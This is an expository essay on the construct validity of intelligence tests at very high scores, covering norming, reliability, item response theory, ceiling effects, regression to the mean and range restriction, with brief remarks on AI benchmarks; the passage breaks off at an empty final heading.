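# Construct validity in measuring intelligence at the high end of ability

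## What it means for a test to measure intelligence

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of some attribute. The attribute, called the construct, is something nobody can observe directly, such as general intelligence or anxiety. Psychologists and their critics have argued since the 1920s over whether intelligence tests measure intelligence, and most of the evidence concerns people of fairly ordinary ability, since there are many more of them. Validity is harder to establish in the upper tail of the distribution, such as the top 1 per cent, because a test can work well for nearly everybody and yet fail to separate the ablest people from one another, or separate them by something other than intelligence. The same difficulty now arises with AI models, many of which score close to the maximum on tests that researchers built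 for them.

### From a raw score to an IQ

An intelligence test is a set of items, which are single questions or tasks such as defining a word, repeating a string of digits backwards or completing a pattern. The raw score is the number of items a person gets right, sometimes with extra points for speed. It means little on its own, because 41 out of 60 could be brilliant on a hard test or poor on an easy one. So test publishers first give the test to a norm sample, a group that represents the whole population at each age, and compare later test-takers with that group.

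The publisher works out what share of the norm sample, at the same age, scored below the person, and then looks for the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same share of the curve below it. If that point lies z standard deviations above the middle (the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread), then

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Someone who outscores 84 per cent of their age group has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115. Outscoring 97.7 per cent gives an IQ of 130, and outscoring 99.87 per cent gives 145. The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and so is the bell shape, which the procedure would produce whatever the raw scores looked like. Early testers calculated IQ as a quotient, which modern tests no longer do. The American psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), described a child's IQ as the ratio of tested intelligence to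 physical age, so that a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120.

An IQ score is a rank. A score of 145 means that about one person in 740 scores at least that high, not that the person has 45 per cent more intelligence than average. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann warned that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales. He pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, in soldiers or in bricks.

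At the high end, there are also too few people to rank against. A norm sample of 2,000 should contain two or three people above 145, spread over all ages, and has only about a one in sixteen chance of containing anyone above 160. A reported IQ of 160 therefore comes mostly from the shape of the normal curve, with hardly any comparison to actual test-takers.

One reason to report a single number for intelligence is that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, so people who are good with words tend to be good with patterns too. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) treat this finding, called the positive manifold, as the empirical core of intelligence research. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this shared variation. Kovacs and Conway (2019) write that g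 is statistically almost indistinguishable from fluid reasoning, the ability to solve novel problems without relying on acquired skills or knowledge. Researchers have not settled what g is. If a causal factor lies behind it, nobody had identified that factor when Kovacs (2016) reviewed the question.

### Consistent scores and valid scores

Reliability is how consistent scores are when somebody repeats the measurement. In test theory, it is the variance of people's long-run average scores divided by the variance of their scores on a single occasion. At a reliability of 0.9, nine tenths of the variance comes from stable differences between people and one tenth from luck, mood and the choice of questions. Intelligence tests do well by this standard, and have since early in their history. Boring listed two findings among the basic facts of the field. People who retake a test cannot change their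 scores very much, and a different test shows approximately the same differences between them.

But a stable difference in scores may reflect something other than intelligence. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, gives the example of hair length, which can be measured reliably but does not measure intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which introduced construct validity to most psychologists, mentions a test of reasoning from data on which scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Because such a habit is stable, it can raise a test's reliability while making the score a worse measure of reasoning.

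For AI models, the test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and researchers use to compare models. Its makers usually want to conclude something broader than the score, for example that a model which solves 80 per cent of a set of mathematics problems reasons well. That conclusion is a claim about a construct, and the theory of validity covers it with little difficulty. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) applies the principles of validity to any summary of consistent performance, and to attributes of groups, objects and institutions as well as persons.

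Unlike an intelligence test score, an AI benchmark score is normally a percentage of tasks solved, with no norm sample for comparison. Researchers can rank models against each other, but the models on a leaderboard are not a sample from any population, and many of them share training data, methods or a parent model. Intelligence tests also rely on a century of evidence about how human abilities correlate, and researchers cannot assume that a machine's abilities correlate in the same way.

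### From a criterion to a network of laws

For roughly the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists usually judged a test's validity by correlation. They chose a criterion, an outcome outside the test such as school marks or job performance, and checked how closely scores went with it. The Binet scale, the forerunner of modern IQ tests, won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Some psychologists went further, such as J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom cited this remark as an absurdity in his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*.

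Cronbach and Meehl had served on an American Psychological Association committee to decide what test-makers should check before publishing a test. They objected to relying on criteria because a criterion is often no better than the test it is used to judge. Suppose that a psychiatrist's ratings are the criterion for a test of "compulsive rigidity", and that the psychiatrist rated a rather easy-going patient as rigid because the patient straightened a desk blotter. It is hard to see why that rating should be the standard for judging the test.

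Cronbach and Meehl compared testing with the history of temperature measurement. People first judged heat by touch, and they took the mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. They then found that it was more regular than touch, and eventually physicists explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would correct a thermometer reading by touch. Intelligence tests had gone through some of the same stages by 1955. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would not have concluded that the test had failed. They would have looked for an explanation in the child's personality or study skills, or in the teachers.

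They replaced the single criterion with what they called a nomological network, a system of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. In their worked example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation might reflect proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the same test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This is the pattern one would predict if the test measured proneness to anxiety rather than ambition.

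The network can also change the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who finds that vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities correlate with one another but not with reaction time, and who concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. The investigator then finds that a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the tester explains entirely in mime, depends strongly on the factor those four tests share, which is evidence against the verbal theory.

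Cronbach and Meehl hoped to put numbers, or at least bounds, on construct validity. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36 per cent of that variance reflects creativity. The true share would lie between 36 and 84 per cent. Cronbach and Meehl noted that such calculations assume linear relations. The calculations also describe the sample as a whole, so they would not show whether the share was, for example, 80 per cent among average scorers but 20 per cent among the best.

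Interpreting an IQ of 160, then, requires the network to include a law that distinguishes what people at 160 do from what people at 140 do, and observations that support it. Cronbach and Meehl were confident about the child with an IQ of 135 because a great deal of evidence about children's scores had accumulated. Such evidence is scarcer at higher scores because fewer people have them.

### Two threats and five kinds of evidence

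Messick, who worked at the American testing organisation ETS, combined the separate kinds of validity into a single concept. He saw validity as a judgement, based on evidence about content, criteria and consequences, about what scores mean and the actions people base on them. Whether a score means the same thing across different people and settings is an empirical question that always remains open.

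Messick named two ways a score can lose its meaning and held that both occur in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct, as when an intelligence test consists entirely of analogies. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a physics exam written in dense prose holds back poor readers who know the physics. It can also make a test too easy for some, and Messick's examples are a reading passage that some candidates already know well and a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece some of the musicians have practiced.

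Irrelevant easiness matters a good deal at the high end of ability because it produces very high scores. It is also the obvious worry when an AI model's training data included the benchmark's questions or close variants of them. Preparation does not always make a score misleading, though. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, held that a test still works as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score.

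What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people disagree about it. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power," a broader construct described in American teachers' standards.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, adopted most of this way of thinking. Under the 2014 edition's definition, validity depends on how well theory and evidence back a particular reading of the scores for a particular purpose. Anyone who speaks of "the validity of the test" should therefore say which interpretation they mean. The *Standards* sort the evidence into five kinds, and the last column of the table applies each kind to very high scores.

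| Kind of evidence | What investigators look at | What would support a very high score |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the items cover the construct | Hard items of every type, including types that are difficult to make hard |
| Response processes | How test-takers arrive at their answers | Records of how top scorers solve the hardest items |
| Internal structure | Whether items and subtests correlate as the theory predicts | The predicted pattern among high scorers taken alone |
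| Relations to other variables | Correlations with other tests and with outcomes | Outcomes that still differ between high and very high scorers |
| Consequences | Whether testing brings the benefits its users claim, and whether any harm comes from a flaw in the score | Evidence that selecting on very high scores does better than selecting on merely high ones |

The *Standards* do not require all five sources of evidence in every case, but they do call for support for each proposition that an interpretation relies on. Strong support for one proposition does not make up for weak support for another. In discussing prediction, the *Standards* also note that the range of scores over which a test needs to be accurate depends on what the test is for. An army that wants to screen out the bottom tenth of recruits needs accuracy at low scores. A mathematics institute choosing among applicants who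 all excelled at school needs accuracy at high scores, which the army's evidence does not establish.

A test must also have measurement invariance, which means that the same score represents the same ability in different groups of test-takers. Researchers usually check this between men and women or between ethnic groups, but it also applies to comparisons between high and average scorers, and between people and AI models.

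It is tempting to check invariance through prediction: if a point on the test goes with the same gain in job performance in both groups, surely the test measures the same thing in both. Borsboom, drawing on work by the statistician Roger Millsap, explains why this fails. Suppose that job performance rises by b for each unit of ability, and that the test score equals ability plus random error. The slope that an investigator finds when predicting performance from scores is then

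b × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of ability in the group and E is the variance of the error. Take E to be 25 in both groups. In a broad population with V = 200, the slope comes to about 0.89b. In a group that some other procedure has already selected for high ability, V might be only 25, and the slope drops to 0.5b. The test measures the same ability equally well in both groups, and its scores still predict less per point in the selected one. Equal slopes here would actually be a sign that something had changed. So a weaker link between scores and success among the very able is not by itself proof that the test has stopped measuring intelligence.

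The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed organizing validity evidence as an argument. Whoever interprets a score sets out each inference from performance to conclusion, then tests the inferences, starting with the weakest. For an IQ of 160, the inferences might be that the examiner scored the answers correctly, that the person would do about as well on another set of items of the same kind, that people who do that well on such items also do unusually well on intellectual problems outside the test, and that the university should therefore admit this person ahead of someone with 145. Each inference needs its own support, and the first two are usually much easier to defend than the others. Borsboom disagrees with Kane about what validity is, but in a 2009 handbook review he described Kane's chapter as a blueprint for building such arguments.

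### The attribute as a cause

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that most of this literature has answered the wrong question. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Correlations and expert reviews can help establish whether a test meets this definition, but they don't make it valid. Borsboom compares validity to truth and validation to the testing of theories, because a theory can be false even when the case for it is excellent.

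The argument against treating correlation as proof of measurement is that a test can correlate with something it does not measure. The loudness of thunder may correlate almost perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, since both depend on the size and distance of the discharge, but an instrument that measures loudness does not measure intensity. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Correlations also depend on the sample. If a set of rods are all the same length, the correlation between their real length and a ruler's readings is zero, even though the ruler works. Similarly, people at the high end of ability who have all passed the same severe selection may differ little, so a low correlation among them can mean either that the test is bad or that the group has a narrow range of ability.

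Borsboom objects that psychology has no nomological networks, only what the thesis calls "nomological sketchwork". If intelligence is whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminality, far too many things qualify. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* likewise proposes dropping the networks and judging psychological theories by how well they explain. Borsboom also disputes the idea that validity belongs to interpretations, using a one-item test that asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure nothing psychological" is well supported, and therefore valid on this view, even though the test itself is invalid.

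Borsboom accepts the objection that intelligence is not the sort of thing that could make a particular person give a particular answer. He makes the weaker claim that *differences* in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores. Few people would deny that differences in intelligence exist.

For very high scores, the causal account requires evidence that differences in intelligence among people at that level still cause differences in their scores, and preferably an explanation of how. This condition fails if the test has a ceiling, a level of ability above which real differences no longer affect scores. It also fails if scores still differ, but only because of practice or fast handwriting. Since the condition can hold in one range of scores and fail in another, it seems best to assess validity separately for each range. Borsboom, however, treats validity as all or nothing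 and does not tie it to a range of scores.

This definition is so strict that hardly anyone can show that a test meets it. Borsboom concedes that saying a test does so is among the more serious claims a scientist can make, and difficult to prove or refute. For general intelligence (g), even the first half of the definition is in doubt, because g may not be a single attribute. Kovacs and Conway's process-overlap theory explains the positive manifold without such an attribute. Each test draws on several mental processes, and different tests share some of them, so their scores correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues favour a mutualism model, in which abilities such as memory and language strengthen each other as a child develops, and so become correlated without a common cause. In that case g summarises performance across tests but does not cause it, much as the Dow Jones average summarises share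 prices.

Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence "is what the tests test". This is operationalism, the doctrine that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Students have long been taught to laugh at Boring's line, though he offered it only as a starting point, to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend the definition. Van der Maas and colleagues defend it seriously. If g is an index, the test has no underlying attribute to measure correctly or incorrectly, and one should choose the subtests that best predict whatever one cares about, such as success in education or at work. This is consistent with the view of Borsboom, one of those colleagues, that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute causes the scores. If no attribute does, there is no measurement in his sense, and "intelligence" can only be a name for the total.

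An operationalist can accept an IQ of 160, or a benchmark score of 98 per cent, without asking whether it really measures intelligence, because on this view the score means only that the person or model did extremely well on those tasks. A different mix of subtests would be a different index, perhaps with different people at the top. Operationalism still leaves open what the score is useful for. Anyone who wants to conclude that a high scorer will do well at something outside the test needs evidence that the score predicts this, collected among people or models that score that high.

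### One vocabulary test, two groups

Suppose a school gives a sixty-word vocabulary test to a class of fifteen-year-olds, and their scores range from 18 to 47. The pupils with high scores also tend to do well in reading and on reasoning puzzles. The differences in scores also have a plausible cause, since pupils who quickly infer a word's meaning from context learn more words from the same books. On almost any of the accounts above, a teacher has decent grounds for taking the scores as a rough guide to verbal intelligence.

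If twenty professional lexicographers were tested on the same sixty words, they might all score between 57 and 60. One might score 57 after misreading a question and not knowing two terms from heraldry, while another who once edited the heraldry entries scores 60. Nobody would infer that the second is more intelligent. A score of 58 would be astonishing for a pupil but unremarkable for someone who reads definitions for a living, so it does not mean the same thing in the two groups, and measurement invariance fails between them. A language model whose training text included several dictionaries is in a position similar to the lexicographers'.

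The wording is the same in both cases, and the classroom evidence is still sound, but it supports an interpretation of pupils' scores between 18 and 47. Validity belongs to an interpretation of scores over a particular range and for a particular kind of test-taker. Evidence from the middle of the range does not by itself support the same interpretation at the top, so researchers have to study high scores directly. They need to ask four questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

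- Is the score precise at that height? Among the lexicographers a single misread question can move somebody from the top of the group to the middle.
- Does a gap between scores have a fixed size? Three points between pupils at 30 and 33 may reflect much less of a difference in vocabulary than three points between 57 and 60, where the remaining words are very rare, or much more, if the gap at the top comes down to one specialist subject.
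- Is it still the same ability? The pupils' scores reflect how readily they learn words. The lexicographers' scores reflect, at least in part, which entries they have worked on.
- Does more of it matter? A dictionary publisher would want to know whether the lexicographers who score 60 write better definitions than those who score 57, and the test cannot settle that without a look at the definitions.

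## Measurement theory and the loss of precision at high scores

The precision of a test depends on who takes it. Sixty vocabulary questions can separate fifteen-year-olds quite finely and hardly separate lexicographers at all, since lexicographers find most of the words far too easy. Classical test theory, the standard approach for most of the twentieth century, handles this badly. It treats an observed score as a true score (a person's average over many imagined repetitions of the test) plus random error, and it puts the typical size of the error at

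standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

In classical test theory, a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95 has a standard error of measurement of 3.4 IQ points, whether a child scores 100 or 145.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and items' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The psychologist Susan Embretson, in a paper cited by a 2018 tutorial for the test-analysis software dexter, listed five differences between IRT and classical test theory, starting with the standard error. Classical theory applies one standard error to all scores in a particular population, whereas in IRT the standard error varies by score but carries over to other populations.

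### The two-parameter model

A common version of IRT describes each item with two numbers:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a person answers the item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale where the population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An IQ is then 100 + 15θ, so θ = 3 corresponds to an IQ of 145, but this conversion does not establish that each unit of θ is an equal step of ability. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale and is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is one half. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises around that point. For an item with a = 1.5, someone one standard deviation above the item's difficulty has an 82 per cent chance of answering correctly, rising to 95 per cent at two standard deviations and 98.9 per cent at three.

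If a and b are known for every item, a computer can find the θ that makes a person's answers most likely. Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001) does this for a three-item test with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, on which the examinee gets only the middle item wrong. The program starts from an arbitrary guess of θ = 1, compares the answers with the model's probabilities at that ability, and adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch. The guess moves to 0.23, then to 0.32, and then hardly changes. This is 105 on the IQ scale, with a large standard error of 18 points because three answers are very little evidence.

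The standard error comes from a quantity called information. The information in a test at a given ability is the sum, over all its items, of

a² × P × (1 − P)

and the standard error is one over the square root of that sum. The formula is a ratio of two things. As ability rises, the chance of a right answer rises at the rate aP(1 − P), and the square of this rate expresses how strongly the answer depends on ability. The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, which expresses how much the answer depends on luck, is P(1 − P). Dividing the squared rate by the variance leaves a²P(1 − P).

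For a given discrimination a, an item provides the most information about people whose ability θ equals its difficulty b, because their probability P of answering correctly is one half. In Baker's textbook, an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1 provides 0.56 units of information at θ = 1, 0.34 one standard deviation to either side, and 0.11 two standard deviations away.

An item that is much too easy for high scorers barely distinguishes between them. On an item of average difficulty, a person with an IQ of 130 has a 95.3 per cent chance of success and a person with an IQ of 145 has a 98.9 per cent chance. Because both nearly always get it right, a right answer is very weak evidence of which one the test-taker is. A wrong answer would be better evidence, but the person at 145 gives one only about once in 91 attempts, and may then simply have misread the question.

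### Twenty questions of average difficulty

Suppose a test has 20 items, each with a = 1.5 and b = 0. For a person of average ability, P is 0.5 on every item, so each item contributes 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information and the whole test has 11.25. The standard error is 1/√11.25, or 0.30 standard deviations, which is 4.5 IQ points. At an IQ of 145, each item contributes only 0.024 and the whole test has 0.49, so the standard error is 1.43 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding 20 items with the same discrimination and a difficulty of b = 3.

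| True IQ | Chance of a right answer on one item with b = 0 | Chance of getting all 20 right | Standard error, 20 items with b = 0 | Standard error after adding 20 items with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | about one in a million | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 115 | 82% | 2% | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 130 | 95.3% | 38% | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| 145 | 98.9% | 80% | 21 | 4.4 |
| 160 | 99.8% | 95% | 45 | 5.7 |

The standard errors of the 20-item test at IQs of 145 and 160 are best read as signs that the test provides almost no information there, because the formula is an approximation that needs a reasonable number of items near the person's level. Four in five people with an IQ of 145 would answer all 20 items correctly, and a perfect score has no finite estimate because raising θ always makes that score slightly more likely. Baker's textbook notes that computer programs handle this by dropping the person from the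 analysis and printing a row of asterisks. One wrong answer brings the estimate down from infinity to an IQ of 129, and two bring it down to 122.

If ability is normally distributed, about 3 per cent of the population would get full marks, the test's ceiling, and the test could not rank them. Adding more items of the same kind is a poor remedy, because it would take about 460 of them to measure a person at 145 as precisely as the original 20 measure a person at 100.

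The statistics that test manuals have traditionally emphasised don't make this loss of precision at high scores obvious. Averaged over the whole population, the 20-item test has a standard error of 6.4 points and a reliability of about 0.85, which is respectable for such a short test. Both figures depend mostly on people of about average ability, because there are so many of them.

Real tests spread their items over a range of difficulties, so they lose precision more gradually. *A visual guide to item response theory* (Partchev, 2004) plots the standard error for five items with difficulties from −2.2 to 2.0. The error stays fairly flat between θ = −2 and θ = 2, which would be IQs of 70 and 130, and rises outside that range.

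Ceiling effects occur even in tests intended for able people. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, Ackerman and Kanfer (2025) gave the nine parts of the Cognitive Abilities Test (CogAT) to 910 ninth-graders from 15 schools around Atlanta. They used Level G, which the developers considered suitable for high-ability students in that grade. Every part had some students with perfect scores, ranging from 4 students on figure analogies to 46 on paper folding, with 41 on number series. The paper-folding task had 15 items, and the sample averaged 9.5 with a standard deviation of 3.8, so nobody could score more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. Three years later, Ackerman and Kanfer gave vocabulary, mathematics and subject-knowledge tests with college-level ceilings, and no student got full marks on them.

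Ackerman and Kanfer point out that these ceilings make the correlations between CogAT scores and later achievement too low. The reduction across the whole sample was probably small. If the top 5 per cent of a normally distributed group all get the maximum score, the group's correlation with a linearly related outcome shrinks by less than 1 per cent. Such a correlation could look sound even though the scores don't indicate which of the 46 students with perfect paper-folding scores was best at the task.

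### Adding harder items

With 20 items at b = 3, as in the table's last column, the standard error falls from about 21 points to 4.4 at an IQ of 145, and from 45 to 5.7 at 160. It barely changes at 100, because average people get such items right only about once in 91 attempts, so the items add little information about them.

A test-maker with a limited number of items therefore has to decide whom to measure well. Baker's textbook says the ideal general-purpose test has high and equal information at every ability, but notes that this is hard to achieve. For a scholarship exam, it recommends concentrating the information around the cut-off between winners and losers. Adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each item to suit the person's estimated ability, partly avoids the trade-off but still requires a stock of hard items.

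Many tests are most precise in the lower half of the ability range. Mayer, Caruso and Panter (2019), in *Advancing the Measurement of Personal Intelligence with the Test of Personal Intelligence*, describe this as a general weakness of tests that ask people to reason about emotions and personality. On one of them, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, items sensitive to low ability outnumber items sensitive to high ability by three to one. Scores are spread widely below the middle of the distribution and bunched together above it.

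Mayer and colleagues tried to fix their own test of this type, which measures reasoning about personality. A typical question asks what else is likely to be true of someone who is depressed and self-conscious (the answer is that the person is anxious and impulsive). They wrote harder questions, expanded the test from 93 items to 205, gave it to 961 students and fitted the two-parameter model. They used the estimates of b to assemble a harder 66-item form. Between one and two standard deviations above the mean, this form gave clearly more information than a 47-item form made of older questions. The bunching at the top decreased only moderately, with skewness going from −1.01 to −0.79. Some of the gain in information must come from length, since 40 per cent more items of the same kind would alone have cut the standard error by about 16 per cent. Mayer and colleagues say the new form is still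 less informative than one might want at the highest levels.

The parameters a and b are also difficult to estimate for hard items. Partchev explains that researchers must estimate them before any testing, in a calibration study where enough people answer the items. Suppose 2,200 people who represent the population try an item with a = 1.5 and b = 3. About 63 will solve it. Only about two of those 63 will have IQs above 145, and more than 40 will have IQs between 100 and 130, because far more people are in that range. Researchers would be estimating how the item works at 145 almost entirely from people well below 145, and relying on the assumed shape of the curve for the rest.

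Multiple-choice questions make this worse. If everyone who doesn't know the answer has a one-in-five chance of guessing it, there will be more than 400 lucky guesses in addition to the 63 solutions. Guessing also reduces the information an item provides about people whose ability matches its difficulty. In the worked example, a one-in-five chance of guessing each item correctly would raise the error at a score of 145 from 4.4 points to 5.3.

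One way around the shortage is to calibrate the items on people already selected for high ability, though the main obstacle is finding them. The method is sound in principle because a and b describe the item and should be the same in any group, provided the item measures the same ability in all of them.

### Norms for people who are not in the norm sample

An IQ still requires a norm sample of the whole population, even when a test has been calibrated on a selected group. The norm sample of the fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) has 2,200 children. Under a normal curve, 0.135 per cent of people score above 145, which would be about three children in the sample, and 0.003 per cent score above 160, which would be 0.07 children. One would have to test about fourteen such samples to expect a single child above 160.

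The WISC-V sample is also spread across eleven years of age, so if it has equal numbers at every age, each child is ranked against about 200 children. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test norms, names Blom, Rankit and Tukey as three common methods for turning a rank into a point on the normal curve. In a group of 200, all three give the best performer an IQ of 141 or 142, so any higher figure has to come from a model.

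Publishers nevertheless report higher scores. In *Extended Norms*, Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) raised the top of the WISC-V scale to 210 at the request of the National Association for Gifted Children. On the normal curve, about one child in nine trillion would reach 210. They report that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the sample had reached 150 on any composite score. The test has fourteen composites, and about one child in the sample should score above 150 on each. They advise that the new norms are not useful for most children.

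To support the extension, Raiford and colleagues spent years collecting results from 108 highly gifted children, who are hard to find. The group's average full-scale IQ rose from 134.9 under the ordinary norms to 136.3 under the extended ones, and the highest rose from 156 to 162. About 43 per cent of the children got a higher IQ under the extended norms. Raiford and colleagues conclude that these norms differentiate better among highly gifted children. The scores did spread out more, but stretching the top of any scale would have that effect. Only a second test or some outcome measure could show whether the child who now scores 162 is really more able than a child who scores 156.

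The WISC-V conversion tables show how little evidence separates the top scores. Subtest scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. In Matrix Reasoning, where the child completes visual patterns, a child aged about eleven and a half gets an extended score of 24 for earning 31 of the 32 points and 27 for earning all 32. One more correct pattern therefore raises the score by one standard deviation, the equivalent of 15 IQ points. Going from 28 correct to 32 raises it by three standard deviations.

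The statistical models used to norm a test can be inaccurate at extreme scores. Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, describe a method first used for the Wechsler tests in 1981. The publisher computes the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores in each age group, fits smooth curves to both, and assumes that raw scores at every age are normally distributed. A ceiling makes the distribution non-normal, which can badly bias the norms. Lenhard and colleagues had seen systematic deviations at both ends of the range when they fitted such models to reading and vocabulary data. They also simulated an easy, a medium and a hard test in samples of 50 to 1,000 per age group, and compared the resulting norms with 10,000 simulated people per age group. The norming methods differed most at abilities far from the average and on tests that were too easy or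 too hard.

Lenhard and colleagues developed one of the competing methods themselves, so other evidence on which is best would be useful. Urban, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Norming Approaches*, reviewed 121 publications and found the comparisons inconclusive. They also found that some studies had not considered the distributional assumptions their method needed. Norms that make no use of neighbouring age groups are either biased or require very large samples. Covering the top of the scale requires even larger ones. A representative sample would need about 74,000 people to include a hundred above 145, and about three million to include a hundred above 160.

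### Lucky scores

So far the argument has been about how far a score may stray from a person's true level. At the top, errors also have a predictable direction. People with true scores a little below 145 are much more common than people with true scores a little above it. Among those who score exactly 145 on a given day, most are therefore people from below who had some luck. The American statistician Truman Kelley gave a formula for the size of the effect:

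expected true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

For an observed IQ of 145 and a reliability of 0.95, the expected true score is 0.95 × 145 + 0.05 × 100, or about 143. At a reliability of 0.80, it is 136. This is regression to the mean. The expected true score is also the average that people who scored 145 would get on an equivalent test a month later, apart from any benefit of practice. Parents and teachers may look for a cause when a child's score falls from 145 to 136, even though the child's ability has not changed.

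The expected true score is an average, and individuals' true scores vary around it. If the distributions are normal, the typical deviation is about 3 points at a reliability of 0.95 and 6 points at 0.80. The chance that someone who scored 145 has a true score of at least 145 is about one in four on the more reliable test and one in fifteen on the less reliable one.

The formula should use the mean of the group the person comes from. If a selective school's pupils average 120 and the test has a reliability of 0.80, a pupil there who scores 145 has an expected true score of 140, compared with 136 for a child with the same score about whom nothing else is known.

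Kelley's formula also uses one reliability for everybody, which makes its estimates too high when a test loses precision near the top. The 20 items with b = 0 are an extreme case. If ability is normally distributed, the people who get all of them right have an average IQ of about 129, and only about one in 25 of them is above 145. This estimate is much more sensible than infinity, but it depends mostly on the population distribution. The test itself shows only that the person is probably somewhere in the top few per cent.

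### Correlations within the top 1 per cent

Researchers often check whether high scores are meaningful by looking at correlations among high scorers only. These correlations can be lower because high scorers differ less in ability, even if measurement error is no greater. Borsboom used a similar example, rods of equal length, to criticise correlations as evidence. The top 1 per cent of the population in ability starts at an IQ of about 135 and averages 140. The standard deviation within this group is 4.7 points, compared with 15 in the population, because most of its members are just above the threshold.

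Suppose that ability correlates 0.50 with some outcome, such as scientific output measured on a suitable scale, and that the relation is linear. Each standard deviation of ability then adds half a standard deviation of output. Within the top 1 per cent, ability varies by only 0.31 of a population standard deviation, so it accounts for a spread of 0.16 in output. Everything else that affects output (health, persistence, a good supervisor) still produces a spread of 0.87. The correlation in the selected group is

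r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation in the population and u is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.31. This gives 0.18. The ability is the same as before, and an extra IQ point goes with as much extra output as it does among average people. This effect is called range restriction.

A study needs about 29 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 240 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18. A small study of gifted people that finds no significant correlation is therefore weak evidence that additional ability no longer makes a difference.

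The calculation assumed that ability was measured without error. Measurement error reduces reliability more in a selected group, because the error stays the same size while the real differences shrink. The improved 40-item test has a standard error of about 4.5 points at an IQ of 140, nearly as large as the 4.7-point standard deviation of ability within the top 1 per cent, so its reliability in this group is only about 0.52. That lowers the expected correlation from 0.18 to 0.13. With only the 20 items of average difficulty, the reliability would be about 0.07 and the correlation about 0.05, which almost no study could distinguish from zero.

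Ackerman and Kanfer's study had a milder form of this problem, because the students who volunteered were better than average. Their mean grade was a B+, and about 80 per cent of those with complete transcripts took at least one college-level Advanced Placement course. The general ability score from ninth grade correlated 0.39 with final-year grades. Ackerman and Kanfer could not correct this for range restriction because they had no school records for students who did not take part. Grades also have a ceiling. Forty-four students had perfect averages in their final year, and an A in a remedial class counted as much as an A in an Advanced Placement class. Ability correlated 0.58 with the number of Advanced Placement courses taken, which has more room at the top. The higher correlation is consistent with a ceiling on grades hiding differences among strong students, but ability may also be more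 closely related to which courses students choose than to their grades.

When the standard deviations are known, researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the population correlation from the correlation in the selected group. This works only if the relation is linear and the scatter around it is equally wide at all levels of ability. Researchers can't use the correction to test whether ability matters less at the top, because it assumes that ability matters equally at every level.

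### One ability by assumption

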